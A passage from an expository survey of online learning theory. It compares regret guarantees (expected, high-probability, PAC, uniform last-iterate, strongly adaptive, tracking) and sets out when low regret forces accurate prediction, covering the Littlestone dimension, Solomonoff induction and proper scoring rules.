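$$5{,}000 + g(0) - g(5000) \approx 5{,}000.5.$$

After 5,000 rounds, Hedge has made about 4,970 fewer errors than "always 1", and it loses that lead over the second half. In round 9,000, after 3,999 ones in a row, it still guesses 1 with a probability of only about 6 in 100 billion.

The offset is possible because a learner can do better than any one constant for a while. When a random source generates the data, however, the benchmark can be the predictor that uses the source's true probabilities, and no learner can expect to outperform it. Let $\Delta_t$ be the *gap* in round $t$, the learner's expected loss in that round minus the benchmark's. The gaps are never negative, so if they add up to at most 59, at most 590 rounds can have a gap above 0.1. The learner can still make rare errors, but an early lead can no longer offset a long run of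 them. Most guarantees about individual rounds therefore assume a random source.

### Expected regret and the regret of one run

A bound on expected regret averages over runs as well as rounds, so it can hold even when the regret in some runs is much larger. The effect is large in the *multi-armed bandit*, a game in which the learner picks one of $K$ actions, called arms, each round and sees only that arm's loss. Exp3, the standard adaptation of Hedge to this game, estimates the losses it cannot see. *On First-Order Bounds, Variance and Gap-Dependent Bounds for Adversarial Bandits* (2019) proves that Exp3 and several related algorithms can have a regret of at least $n/4$ over $n$ rounds, with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ grows. In these runs, the best arm's estimated loss is so high after the first half that the algorithm never plays it in the second. Exp3's expected regret is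 still of order $\sqrt{n}$, so in other runs it must beat the best single arm by an amount proportional to $n$.

The variant Exp3.P avoids this by adding a small bonus to its estimate of each arm's gain. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) restates the Exp3.P bound with explicit constants. For two arms, 10,000 rounds and losses between 0 and 1, the regret is at most about 1,390 with 99% probability. Hedge, which uses the losses of both arms, has regret below about 211 with the same probability. According to *An algorithm with nearly optimal pseudo-regret for both stochastic and adversarial bandits* (2016), a bound of the same order for Exp3.P also holds against an adaptive adversary.

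When a random source generates the data, unlucky data can also ruin a run. Frey and colleagues proved in February 2026 what seems to be the first high-probability bound for predicting a general random sequence without expert advice. Their learner has a probability distribution $Q$ over whole sequences, which may differ from the true distribution $P$, and always makes the prediction that is best according to $Q$. The benchmark does the same with $P$. Let $\Delta$ be the average regret per round over $T$ rounds, with losses between 0 and 1. Let $D$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the expected logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the sequence. Neri Merhav and Meir Feder had shown in 1998 that the expected value of $\Delta$ is at most $\sqrt{D/(2T)}$. The new bound is that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

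$$\Delta < 2\sqrt{\frac{D}{T\delta}} + \sqrt{\frac{8 \ln (2/\delta)}{T}}.$$

A bound that holds with high probability is much looser than the bound on expected regret. Let $Q$ be an equal mixture of 1,024 candidate sources, one of them the true one, so that $D$ is at most $\ln 1024 \approx 6.9$. Over 10,000 rounds, the expected regret is at most 0.019 per round. The bound that holds with 90% probability is 0.22, and the one that holds with 99% probability is 0.59, which is useless for predicting bits. Over a million rounds, the 99% bound falls to 0.059.

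Frey and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions, no bound of this form can replace $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ with a smaller power of $1/\delta$. Their counterexample uses the symbols 0, 1 and 2. With a small probability, say 1%, the first symbol is 0 and every later symbol is 2. Otherwise the symbols are independent and mostly 1. The learner's $Q$ treats the symbols as independent, so it always predicts 1, no matter how many 2s it has seen. Its regret is zero in 99% of runs. In the other 1%, it is wrong in every round after the first, when an informed predictor would be right, so its expected regret is only 0.01 per round.

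This learner fails because it starts with almost no weight on the true source. A mixture that gives the true source a reasonable weight would recover after a few 2s, so the counterexample does not rule out a better bound for such mixtures. A high-probability bound still limits only the total of a run. Frey and colleagues note that it adds nothing to the expected bound when the sequence is fixed and the learner is deterministic, because then only one run is possible.

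### Counting the bad rounds

Another approach is to count the rounds in which the learner does badly. Dann and colleagues do this for reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeats a task and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Bandits are the simplest case. Let $N_\varepsilon$ be the number of rounds, over an infinite run, in which the gap exceeds $\varepsilon$. The PAC criterion, short for "probably approximately correct", sets a fixed finite limit on $N_\varepsilon$ and lets an algorithm exceed that limit with a probability of no more than $\delta$. The learner that errs on the powers of two fails this test because its $N_{0.5}$ is infinite.

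A PAC guarantee is limited because it covers only one value of $\varepsilon$. An algorithm can satisfy it with a gap of $\varepsilon/2$ in every round. Many algorithms behave similarly because they stop learning once they have found a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best, and their regret then grows in proportion to $T$.

In bandits, a finite limit on bad rounds also conflicts with low expected regret. Suppose arm A pays 1 with probability 0.55 and arm B pays 1 with probability 0.5, and that with some probability $\beta$ a learner tries B at most 100 times in total. Now raise B's probability to 0.6, making it the better arm. Each possible outcome of trying B is at least 0.8 times as likely as before. So with probability at least $\beta \times 0.8^{100}$, or about $\beta$ times 2 in 10 billion, the learner still tries B at most 100 times and loses an average of 0.05 on every other round.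 Its expected regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$, though very slowly. To keep expected regret sublinear in every such bandit, a learner must try every arm infinitely often, including the bad ones. The conflict comes from limited feedback, since a learner that sees what every arm would have paid does not need to try the worse one.

Dann and colleagues propose *Uniform-PAC*, a criterion requiring that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, $N_\varepsilon$ stays below a polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ and $\log(1/\delta)$ for all $\varepsilon$ at once. Whenever these bounds hold, the gap converges to zero. If the polynomial is of order $1/\varepsilon^2$, the criterion also implies a high-probability regret bound of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors.

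Common algorithms fail to meet the criterion because they keep returning to bad actions. An *optimistic* algorithm adds a bonus for uncertainty to its estimate of each action's value and takes the action with the highest sum. After $T$ rounds and $n$ trials of an action, the usual bonus is about $\sqrt{(\ln T)/n}$. If the algorithm stops trying a bad action, $n$ stays fixed while $\ln T$ keeps growing, so the bonus eventually becomes large enough that the algorithm tries the action again. Dann and colleagues' algorithm, UBEV, uses a bonus of about $\sqrt{(\ln \ln n)/n}$, which changes only when the algorithm tries the action.

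Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, writes that sufficiently tight regret analyses can be converted back into PAC guarantees. This is compatible with the errors on powers of two only because Steier uses a different definition, under which a PAC algorithm must output one good policy after a set number of rounds. A low-regret learner in a fixed random environment can do that by picking one of its past policies at random, since most of them were good, but conversions of this kind don't limit the number of bad rounds still to come.

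### A limit on every round

A uniform-PAC learner makes finitely many errors of any given size, but one of them may come in round ten million. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, close this loophole by limiting the gap in each round. Their *uniform last-iterate* guarantee requires that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

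$$\Delta_t \le F(\delta, t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

where $F$ is a product of powers of $1/t$ and $\log t$ and depends polynomially on $\log(1/\delta)$. In the worst case, $F$ can shrink no faster than $1/\sqrt{t}$.

Suppose $F$ is $C/\sqrt{t}$ for some constant $C$. The gap can then exceed $\varepsilon$ only while $t < C^2/\varepsilon^2$, which limits both the number of such rounds and when they can happen. Adding up the gaps gives a regret of at most $2C\sqrt{T}$. So the guarantee on each round implies guarantees on the number of large gaps and on their total, and small gaps in early rounds no longer leave room for a large one later.

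Liu and colleagues show that elimination algorithms reach this rate up to logarithmic factors. These algorithms keep a list of candidate arms, play only those arms, and permanently remove an arm once the evidence shows it is worse than another. Optimistic algorithms do not reach the rate. For example, lil'UCB has a near-optimal uniform-PAC guarantee, but on some two-armed bandits it plays an arm with a gap of order $t^{-1/4}$ in some late round $t$. Ignoring constants, that gap is 0.1 at $t = 10{,}000$, compared with a bound of 0.01 for elimination.

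The guarantee allows the algorithm to eliminate the best arm by mistake with probability up to $\delta$. Because elimination is permanent, the algorithm will then be wrong in every later round. By the argument with arms A and B, a learner with this guarantee cannot also have sublinear expected regret in every bandit.

Zhan, Han and Zhang (2025), in *Last-Iterate Analyses of FTRL with the 1/2-Tsallis Entropy in Stochastic Bandits*, study an algorithm that has near-optimal regret against an adversary. They prove that if the losses instead come from a fixed random source, the algorithm's expected gap in round $t$ is at most a constant divided by $t$. For two arms whose average losses differ by 0.1, the part of this constant that depends on the problem exceeds ten billion. If one arm is uniquely best, $1/t$ is also the fastest rate this algorithm can achieve, so the expected number of times it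 plays a worse arm grows like $\ln T$.

All these limits on bad rounds assume that the environment's probabilities stay fixed. Zhan and colleagues restrict their analysis to that case because the best arm may change drastically when an adversary sets the losses.

### Regret on every interval

An adversary can keep the chance of an error at one half or more in every round, so guarantees that hold against an adversary have to cover stretches of rounds. Regret over a stretch can still reveal a failure like Hedge's on the two blocks, where the regret over the last 5,000 rounds alone is about 4,971.

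Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015), in *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, call a learner *strongly adaptive* if its regret on every interval is, up to factors that are powers of $\log T$, as low as if it had been designed for that interval alone. The regret bound needs to vary with the interval's length because, as Orabona points out, a single bound for all lengths could not be smaller than about $\sqrt{T}$, which is meaningless for intervals shorter than that (about 100 rounds when $T = 10{,}000$).

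Daniely and colleagues build a strongly adaptive learner out of any ordinary low-regret algorithm:

1. They divide time into consecutive blocks of length 1, again into blocks of length 2, and so on for every power of two. Each block gets its own copy of the algorithm, which starts afresh when the block begins and stops when it ends.
2. In each round the learner picks one of the running copies at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and follows it. Only about $\log_2 t$ copies are running in round $t$.
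3. After the outcome, the weight of a copy rises if it did better than the learner and falls if it did worse.

On the two-block sequence, new copies start in rounds 5,120, 6,144 and 8,192 and run for 1,024, 2,048 and 8,192 rounds respectively. They receive only ones, so they soon predict 1 and gain weight. For two rules, the resulting regret on an interval of $\tau$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{\tau}\,\log T$ on any sequence. The constants in the proof are large, so the bound is smaller than the interval length only for intervals of some hundreds of thousands of rounds.

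Strong adaptivity prevents an early lead from hiding later errors, because regret is measured separately on every interval. It does not rule out rare errors. The learner that errs on the powers of two has regret of at most $1 + \log_2 \tau$ on every interval of length $\tau$, which easily satisfies the definition. Strong adaptivity also requires full feedback. Daniely and colleagues prove that no bandit algorithm can be strongly adaptive, even for simple problems with a few experts.

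### Comparison with rules that change

The failure on the two blocks also shows up as regret if the comparison class contains rules that switch. Over 10,000 rounds, 20,000 rules predict one bit and switch to the other at most once. One of them predicts the two-block sequence perfectly, so Hedge with this larger class makes at most $\sqrt{(10{,}000 \times \ln 20{,}000)/2}$, or about 223, expected errors, compared with 5,000 before.

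Keeping a weight for every switching rule soon becomes impractical. Fixed Share, an algorithm Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth published in 1998, avoids this by running Hedge on only the original rules. After each round, it moves a small fraction of each rule's weight to the others, so that no rule's weight becomes so small that it takes thousands of rounds to recover. With a learning rate of 0.089 and a fraction of 1/10,000, Fixed Share is expected to make about 90 errors on the two blocks, roughly 70 of them just after the switch.

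*Tracking regret* is regret against a sequence of experts that changes only a few times. For $K$ experts and a sequence with $S$ stretches, Fixed Share's tracking regret is of order $\sqrt{ST \log(KT/S)}$. *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) says that this cannot be improved in general. A regret bound on every interval implies a bound on tracking regret, because tracking regret is the sum of the regrets over the stretches. *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) notes that a bound on tracking regret does not always imply one on every interval.

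*Dynamic regret* compares the learner with an arbitrary sequence of predictions, one for each round. *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning* (2026) notes that no learner can keep dynamic regret sublinear in the worst case, because this comparator can be the outcomes themselves. The known bounds therefore depend on the comparator's *path length* $P_T$, the sum of its changes from round to round. For losses convex in the prediction, the best possible bound is of order $\sqrt{T(1 + P_T)}$. If the comparator changes by a fixed amount in most rounds, $P_T$ is proportional to $T$ and the bound is no better than a constant loss per round.

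The learner's predictions must also be able to move. *When Is Tracking Affordable?* (2026) considers a longer version of the two-block sequence, in which the target jumps between two extremes in equal blocks. In a 240-round example, a learner whose predictions can move only a quarter as far as the target incurs at least 36% of the maximum possible loss, even if it knows the whole sequence in advance.

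Even a low bound on dynamic regret limits only the total regret over all rounds. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025), on estimating the changing goals behind observed decisions, warns that such a bound does not imply accurate estimates at each point in time.

### Good forecasts with high regret

A learner with low regret can still predict badly in particular rounds, and good predictions can have high regret. *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* (Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor, 2016) describes a setting in which the best possible forecasts have high regret. The paper is about predicting the results of computations too large to run, where a learner may have to make many predictions before it finds out whether an early one was right.

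In their example, the environment tosses a fair coin and uses the result as the outcome of one round. It uses a second toss for the next 10 rounds, a third for the next 100, and so on. The forecaster learns the result of a toss only after making all its predictions about it, so the best forecast in every round is 0.5, with a squared loss of 0.25. The class also contains two "gamblers", one always certain of heads and the other of tails.

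After five tosses, 11,111 rounds have passed and the best forecaster has lost about 2,778. The fifth toss alone accounts for 10,000 rounds. Whichever way it landed, one gambler was right in all 10,000, so that gambler has lost at most 1,111, the number of earlier rounds. The best forecaster's regret is therefore at least 1,667, or 15% of the number of rounds, and the same percentage applies after every later toss. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no other forecaster can make its average expected regret go to zero here.

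Over $T$ rounds, the best rule in hindsight normally gains about $\sqrt{T}$ from luck, so its gain per round shrinks toward zero as $T$ grows. Here the luck does not average out, because the 11,111 rounds contain only five independent events and the last outweighs the rest.

Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, EvOp, handles this by comparing two forecasters only on selected rounds. After selecting one round, it waits for that outcome before selecting another. In the example, this selects at most one round per toss, so a gambler can no longer make up for many wrong guesses with one lucky toss. On each selected round, a gambler loses 0.5 on average and the best forecaster loses 0.25. Weighting later rounds less would also work in this example, but it fails if the environment repeats each toss often enough.

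They prove that the difference between EvOp's loss and the loss of a Bayes-optimal forecaster goes to zero, round by round. A forecaster is Bayes-optimal if it minimises expected loss given everything observed so far. The theorem requires a random environment, a countable class that contains such a forecaster, and feedback that eventually arrives for every prediction. If a forecaster in the class is optimal on only some rounds and makes no predictions on the others, EvOp still converges on the rounds it predicts. The known bounds on how long convergence takes are very weak, and there is no guarantee if every forecaster in the class makes suboptimal predictions.

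### The guarantees side by side

In the table, a "fixed random source" is one whose probabilities do not change over time.

| Guarantee | What it bounds | What it leaves open | Where it can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | The total loss relative to the benchmark, averaged over runs | Bad rounds, bad stretches and bad runs | Any sequence |
| High-probability regret | The same total in nearly every run | Bad rounds and stretches | Any sequence; Frey and colleagues' version needs a random source |
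| PAC | The number of rounds with a gap above one chosen $\varepsilon$ | Smaller gaps that last forever, and when the bad rounds come | Fixed random source |
| Uniform-PAC | The number of rounds with a gap above $\varepsilon$, for all $\varepsilon$ at once | When the bad rounds come | Fixed random source |
| Uniform last-iterate | The gap in every round | A small share of runs, in which the learner may be wrong forever | Fixed random source |
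| Strongly adaptive regret | The regret on every interval | Single rounds, very short intervals and rare errors | Any sequence, with full feedback |
| Tracking and dynamic regret | The total loss relative to a changing comparator | Single rounds, and comparators that change often | Any sequence |
| EvOp's convergence | The difference in loss from a Bayes-optimal forecaster, in the limit | How long it takes, and average regret | Random source, with feedback after any finite delay |

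## When low regret does force accurate prediction

A learner's total loss is its regret plus the total loss of the best rule in the class. If the best rule is accurate, low regret makes the learner accurate too. This happens when some rule in the class is right in every round. It also happens when a source in the class generates the data and the learner competes with that source's probabilities, provided the loss function rewards accurate probabilities.

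### A rule that is never wrong

Suppose a class has $N$ rules and one of them is right in every round, though the learner does not know which. The halving algorithm crosses off every rule that has made an error and follows the majority of the rest. When the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules are wrong with it, and the algorithm crosses them off too. After $M$ mistakes, at most $N/2^M$ rules remain. The perfect rule is always among them, so $N/2^M \ge 1$, which means

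$$M \le \log_2 N.$$

If one of the 1,024 rules is perfect, the learner makes at most 10 mistakes, however long the sequence. Without that assumption, Hedge guarantees that regret for the same class is at most 186 over 10,000 rounds and 1,862 over a million.

Halving fails if the best rule makes even one error, because the algorithm then discards it. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (2023) studies the case where the best of $N$ rules errs at most $k$ times. A deterministic algorithm from 1996, Binomial Weights, makes no more mistakes than the largest whole number $d$ for which

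$$d \le \log_2 N + \log_2 \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{d}{i}.$$

For 1,024 rules, this limit is 10 mistakes if the best rule makes none, 13 if it makes one, 26 if it makes five and 40 if it makes ten. The lowest expected number of mistakes a randomized learner can guarantee is $k$ plus a term of order $\sqrt{k \log N} + \log N$. The regret is therefore constant when $k$ is zero, and it grows like $\sqrt{T}$ only when the best rule errs at a steady rate.

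A learner with a finite mistake bound meets Legg's standard of prediction, the strictest, which requires every guess from some round onward to be correct. But the learner usually cannot tell when that round has passed. The rules "always 1" and "1 for a million rounds, then 0" agree for the first million rounds, so no evidence from those rounds can separate them. A learner that has made nine of its ten possible mistakes may go a million rounds without an error and then make the tenth. It can be sure that it will make no more mistakes only if it has made all ten, or if the surviving rules agree about every future round. The bound also gives no guarantee when a rule fits only part of the sequence, because halving drops that rule at its first error.

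### The Littlestone dimension

The halving bound can be far too pessimistic, and it is useless for an infinite class. In 1988, Nick Littlestone introduced a better measure for the version of the game in which the environment shows side information $x_t$ before each prediction. *Multiclass Online Learning and Uniform Convergence* (Hanneke, Moran and colleagues, 2023) describes this measure with a tree. Each node carries side information and has two branches below it, one for outcome 0 and one for outcome 1. The class *shatters* the tree if, for every path from top to bottom, some rule in the class gives exactly the outcomes along that path. The Littlestone dimension $L$ is the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters.

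For example, suppose a scale rings a bell whenever the load is at least $k$ kilograms, where $k$ is an unknown whole number from 1 to 8. The class has eight rules, one for each $k$. An adversary can start with a load of 4 kg. If the bell rings, $k$ is between 1 and 4, and the next load is 2 kg. If it doesn't ring, $k$ is between 5 and 8, and the next load is 6 kg. A third load then separates the two remaining values of $k$. Each of the eight paths fits one value of $k$, so the class shatters a tree of depth 3. A tree of depth 4 has 16 paths and would need 16 different rules, so the dimension is exactly 3.

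The adversary can use the tree to force $L$ mistakes on any deterministic learner. At each node, starting from the top, it waits for the learner's guess, announces the opposite outcome and moves down the branch for that outcome. Some rule fits every outcome it announces, so the assumption that a perfect rule exists still holds. Against a randomized learner, it can force at least $L/2$ mistakes in expectation.

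Littlestone's Standard Optimal Algorithm never makes more than $L$ mistakes. In each round it splits the surviving rules by what they predict and guesses the outcome whose group has the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have the same dimension as the whole set. If they did, placing their trees under a common first question would give a shattered tree one level deeper, which contradicts the definition. So each mistake lowers the dimension of the surviving rules by at least one. The dimension starts at $L$ and cannot fall below zero while any rule survives, so this can happen at most $L$ times.

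The dimension can be small even when the class is infinite. If the bell rings only at one exact load, the learner can guess "silent" until the bell rings, so it makes at most one mistake. But if the threshold of the first scale can be any real number, the adversary can keep halving the interval of possible thresholds forever. The dimension is then infinite, and a deterministic learner can be wrong in every round even though some threshold in the class fits all the outcomes.

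### The same class without a perfect rule

The Littlestone dimension $L$ also determines whether low regret is possible when no rule is perfect. *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) proves that, for two possible outcomes, the best possible regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{LT}$, which settled a question open since 2009.

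The eight-rule scale shows where the square root comes from. The adversary splits 10,000 rounds into three equal blocks. In every round of the first block, it shows a load of 4 kg and tosses a coin to decide whether the bell rings. It then moves down the branch for the more frequent outcome and repeats the process for the second and third blocks. Any learner is wrong in 5,000 rounds on average. Some value of $k$ matches the more frequent outcome in all three blocks, and in each block this outcome beats an even split by about 23 rounds on average. The learner's expected regret is therefore at least 69. When one of the eight rules is perfect, a learner can limit its mistakes to three.

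Hanneke and colleagues get an upper bound for an infinite class by reducing the class to a finite list of experts. Each expert runs the Standard Optimal Algorithm but updates it only in a preselected set of at most $L$ rounds. One expert updates exactly when the algorithm would make mistakes if it saw only the rounds the best rule predicts correctly, so this expert makes at most $L$ more errors than the best rule. Running Hedge on the list gives a regret of order $\sqrt{LT \log(T/L)}$. This is slightly worse than the optimum for two outcomes, but the method works for any number of possible outcomes.

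In these games the adversary chooses the side information freely. *The Complexity of Sequential Prediction in Dynamical Systems* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2024) studies the case where the side information is the previous state of a system and the learner must predict the next state. If a rule in the class governs the system, the adversary's choices are much more limited. Suppose the states are numbers from 0 to 1, and a rule with threshold $k$, strictly between 0 and 1, sends numbers at or above $k$ to 1 and numbers below $k$ to 0. The system then reaches 0 or 1 in one step and stays there, so a learner can predict the whole sequence with at most one mistake, even if it ends up knowing almost nothing about $k$.

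If no rule governs the system, the adversary can alternate between jumping to a random number among the thresholds still possible and jumping to 0 or 1 by coin toss. The learner and all the rules miss every random jump, but some threshold fits all the coin tosses while the learner misses half of them, so the expected regret is $T/4$. Raman and colleagues prove that the Littlestone dimension still determines whether sublinear regret is possible when no rule is perfect, but that some classes with infinite dimension are learnable when a perfect rule exists. They also show that the number of mistakes in that case can grow at any rate, whereas in the ordinary game the best guarantee is either constant or proportional to $T$.

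### A source in the class

If the outcomes are random, even the true source cannot predict them all. The learner can still aim to match the source's probabilities, and under logarithmic loss a bound on regret can guarantee that it does. Suppose the learner forecasts with a mixture $Q$ of candidate sources, in which the true source $P$ has prior weight $w$. The probability that $Q$ gives to a string is the weighted average of the candidates' probabilities, so for every string

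$$Q(y_1, \dots, y_T) \ge w\, P(y_1, \dots, y_T).$$

This property is *dominance*. Taking natural logarithms gives

$$\ln \frac{P(y_1, \dots, y_T)}{Q(y_1, \dots, y_T)} \le \ln \frac{1}{w}.$$

The left side is the learner's regret against $P$ under log loss. As Sterkenburg points out, the bound holds on every sequence, whether or not $P$ generated it.

If $P$ did generate the sequence, the bound also limits the errors in individual rounds, because no early lead can offset them. Ryabko and Hutter (2006), in *On Sequence Prediction for Arbitrary Measures*, write the logarithm as a sum over rounds and take its expectation under $P$:

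$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{T} d_t \le \ln \frac{1}{w}, \qquad d_t = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_t \mid \text{past})}{Q(y_t \mid \text{past})} \,\Big|\, \text{past}\right].$$

Each $d_t$ is a Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true and forecast probabilities for one round, and such a divergence is never negative. For bits, Pinsker's inequality says that $d_t$ is at least $2(p_t - p_t^*)^2$, where $p_t$ is the learner's probability of a 1 and $p_t^*$ is the true one. It follows that

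$$\mathbb{E} \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} (p_t - p_t^*)^2 \le \frac{1}{2} \ln \frac{1}{w}.$$

If $w = 1/1{,}000$, the right side is about 3.45. Every round in which the forecast is off by 0.1 or more adds at least 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such rounds is at most about 345 over an infinite run. Since the sum is finite with probability one, the forecasts converge to the true probabilities.

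The figure of 345 alone allows up to a 1% chance of 34,500 bad rounds in a single run. *On semimeasures predicting Martin-Löf random sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) proves a much sharper tail bound, which lowers the number of bad rounds at that 1% level to about 1,612. The bound limits the total error of a run, so it covers errors of every size at once, as the Uniform-PAC criterion does.

The bad rounds can still come late. Suppose the learner gives equal weight to two sources: a coin that is always fair, and a coin that is fair for a million rounds and then always lands on 1. If the second is the true source, the learner's forecasts are perfect for a million rounds. In the next four rounds, the true probability of a 1 is 1, but the learner forecasts 0.75, 0.83, 0.9 and 0.94. No learner could have prepared for this, because until then the data were equally likely under both sources.

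### Regret that keeps growing

Convergence in every round requires $w$ to be constant, because a regret bound that grows with $T$ allows errors that never stop. Laplace's rule, which forecasts a 1 with probability $(k+1)/(n+2)$ after $k$ ones in $n$ rounds, converges to the right probability for any coin with a fixed bias. The table compares this rule, on a sequence of all ones, with a forecaster that gives a 1 probability 0.5 in rounds 2, 4, 8 and so on, and probability 1 in all other rounds.

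| Forecaster | Regret after 10,000 rounds (log loss) | Probability of a 1 in round 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 13.3 bits | 0.9999 |
| 0.5 on powers of two | 13 bits | 0.5 |

Although the second forecaster never converges, it has slightly lower regret. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) describes a version that spaces the rounds with a forecast of 0.5 further apart, much like Dann and colleagues' construction, so that the regret grows as slowly as one likes.

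Ryabko and Hutter prove that even if the log-loss regret against the true source grows, the forecast error averaged over rounds goes to zero in expectation, as long as the regret is guaranteed to grow more slowly than $T$ on every sequence. This is the best any learner can do for some classes, such as the class of all stationary sources, whose statistical behaviour does not change over time. Some forecaster is accurate on average for every stationary source, but no forecaster's per-round error goes to zero for all of them.

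With a constant $w$, by contrast, the learner's beliefs about the distant future also become accurate. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that the learner's probabilities for events such as "a 0 will appear eventually" approach the true ones.

### Solomonoff's theorem

In Solomonoff induction, the mixture contains every computable source, and a source whose shortest program has $K$ bits gets a weight of roughly $2^{-K}$. By Solomonoff's theorem, if a computable source generates the data, the mixture's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. For a source with weight $2^{-100}$, the expected number of rounds with an error of 0.1 or more is at most about 3,466.

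If the source is deterministic, a simpler bound holds. The mixture's more likely bit is wrong at most $\log_2(1/w)$ times, or 100 in this example. Each time it is wrong, the mixture gave the actual bit a probability of at most one half, while the source gave it probability 1. Each mistake therefore at least halves the ratio $Q/P$, which can never fall below $w$. For an equal mixture of 1,024 deterministic rules, the same argument gives the halving bound of 10 mistakes.

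The mixture makes few mistakes, but Leike notes that on a computable sequence, the probability it gives to the correct next bit approaches 1 more slowly than any computable rate. This is because a short program can print the sequence correctly up to some easily described round, such as round $2^{1000}$, and then deviate. The mixture has to reserve some probability for that program until the round has passed.

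Convergence with probability one still allows failure on a set of sequences with total probability zero. These might all be sequences the source would never plausibly produce, such as endless zeros from a fair coin. Martin-Löf randomness is the standard way to make "plausibly produce" precise. A sequence is random in this sense if there is a constant c such that, for every opening segment of the sequence, the universal mixture's probability is at most c times the source's. Such a sequence passes every computable test of randomness, including the law of large numbers.

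Hutter and Muchnik show that the forecasts of some universal mixtures do not converge to the true probabilities on every random sequence. They take a sequence that is random for a fair coin and build a semimeasure (a probability assignment whose total may fall short of 1) that gives no weight to any sequence after this one in dictionary order. Whenever the random sequence continues with 01, the semimeasure assigns probability 1 to the 0, because a 1 would lead to a later sequence. They then mix eight parts of this semimeasure with one part of an ordinary universal mixture, so the result is also universal. In a fixed fraction of all rounds, the new mixture assigns the actual bit a probability of at least 2/3, although the true probability is 1/2.

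On this sequence the mixture's total log loss stays within a constant of the fair coin's, because dominance limits how far it can rise above the coin's loss and randomness limits how far it can fall below. So even bounded log-loss regret against the true source does not guarantee accurate probabilities on every random sequence. Hutter and Muchnik also construct a predictor that does converge on all of them, but it does not dominate every source in Solomonoff's class. They left open whether some universal mixtures converge on every random sequence. Leike reports that later work by Tor Lattimore and Hutter showed that this does not hold in general.

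### The loss has to reward accurate probabilities

Under 0-1 loss, a learner can have zero regret against the true source and still be wrong about its probabilities forever. In Leike's example, each outcome is 1 with probability 1/3, but the forecaster always believes the probability is 1/4. Both probabilities are below one half, so the forecaster always guesses 0, as it would if it knew the true probability. Under other losses, such as log loss, its wrong belief would give it positive expected regret.

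| Loss | Expected regret against the true source over 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0-1 | 0 |
| Squared | 69 |
| Logarithmic (natural log) | 174 |

The error can matter in other decisions. For example, a bet that costs 30 and pays 100 if the outcome is 1 gains 3.33 on average, but the forecaster would turn it down. Squared and logarithmic loss are *strictly proper*, which means that forecasting the true probability gives a lower expected loss than any other forecast. The 0-1 loss depends only on which side of one half the forecast falls.

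Accurate probabilities lead to low 0-1 regret. Leike proves that if the true probability is always at least $\varepsilon$ away from one half, the expected 0-1 regret is at most the total divergence divided by $\varepsilon$. For a coin with probability 1/3 and a prior weight of 1/1,000, this bound is about 41 extra errors over an infinite run. When the true probability is close to one half, a small error in the forecast can change the guess, and the general bound grows with the square root of the informed predictor's expected errors.

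### Comparison with an expert who knows the probabilities

The choice of comparators can also make low regret equivalent to accurate prediction, even when forecasts affect the outcomes. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, consider a forecaster whose announcement $p$ changes the probability of the event to $f(p)$. For example, a newspaper's forecast of a bank run may lead readers to withdraw their money. The comparison class contains every expert who sees the forecast, and so knows $f(p)$, but does not know the outcome. The best of these experts always announces $f(p)$. Under squared loss, the forecaster's expected regret in a round is then

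$$(p - f(p))^2,$$

which is the squared error of its forecast.

The theorem applies to any strictly proper loss if the scores have bounded variance and if $f$ and the expected scores are continuous on a closed set containing the forecasts. With probability one, regret is sublinear if and only if the average distance between $p$ and $f(p)$ goes to zero. The forecasts need not converge, and rare errors can continue forever.

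This equivalence fails if each comparator is scored on the outcomes that its own forecasts would have caused, as Jagadeesan and others proposed in 2022. Suppose $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p$. The only accurate forecast is 0.6, and its expected squared loss is 0.24. Announcing 1 raises the true probability to 0.8, so the forecast is off by 0.2, but its expected loss is only 0.2 because the outcome has become easier to predict. The accurate forecaster therefore has a regret of 0.04 per round, while the forecaster who announces 1 has none. Oesterheld and colleagues instead score every expert on the outcomes that the learner's forecasts caused, which reverses the two figures.

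Achieving low regret against experts this well informed is as hard as predicting accurately. An opponent who always picks the outcome with the lower forecast probability keeps regret at or above 0.25 per round.

### Frequencies that survive an adversary

For some classes of patterns, a learner can estimate how often they have occurred even when an adversary can make single outcomes unpredictable. Alon and colleagues analyse a game in which an adversary presents one item per round and a sampler decides whether to keep it. The adversary sees each decision before choosing the next item. At the end, for every set in some family, the proportion of sampled items in that set should be within $\varepsilon$ of the proportion among all the items presented.

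Suppose the items are real numbers and the sets are "all numbers up to $k$". The adversary can make any small sample unrepresentative by a form of bisection. If the sampler keeps an item, the adversary makes all later items larger than it, and if the sampler rejects an item, the adversary makes all later items smaller. Every number in the sample is then below every rejected number. If the sampler keeps 100 of 10,000 items, the set of numbers up to the largest one kept contains the whole sample but only 1% of the stream.

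This attack follows a Littlestone tree, with the sampler's decisions in place of outcomes. It needs a new level of the tree in every round, so it can go on indefinitely only if the dimension is infinite. Alon and colleagues prove that a family allows reliable sampling against every such adversary if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite, which is the condition for sublinear regret. To succeed with probability $1 - \delta$, the sampler needs at most a constant times

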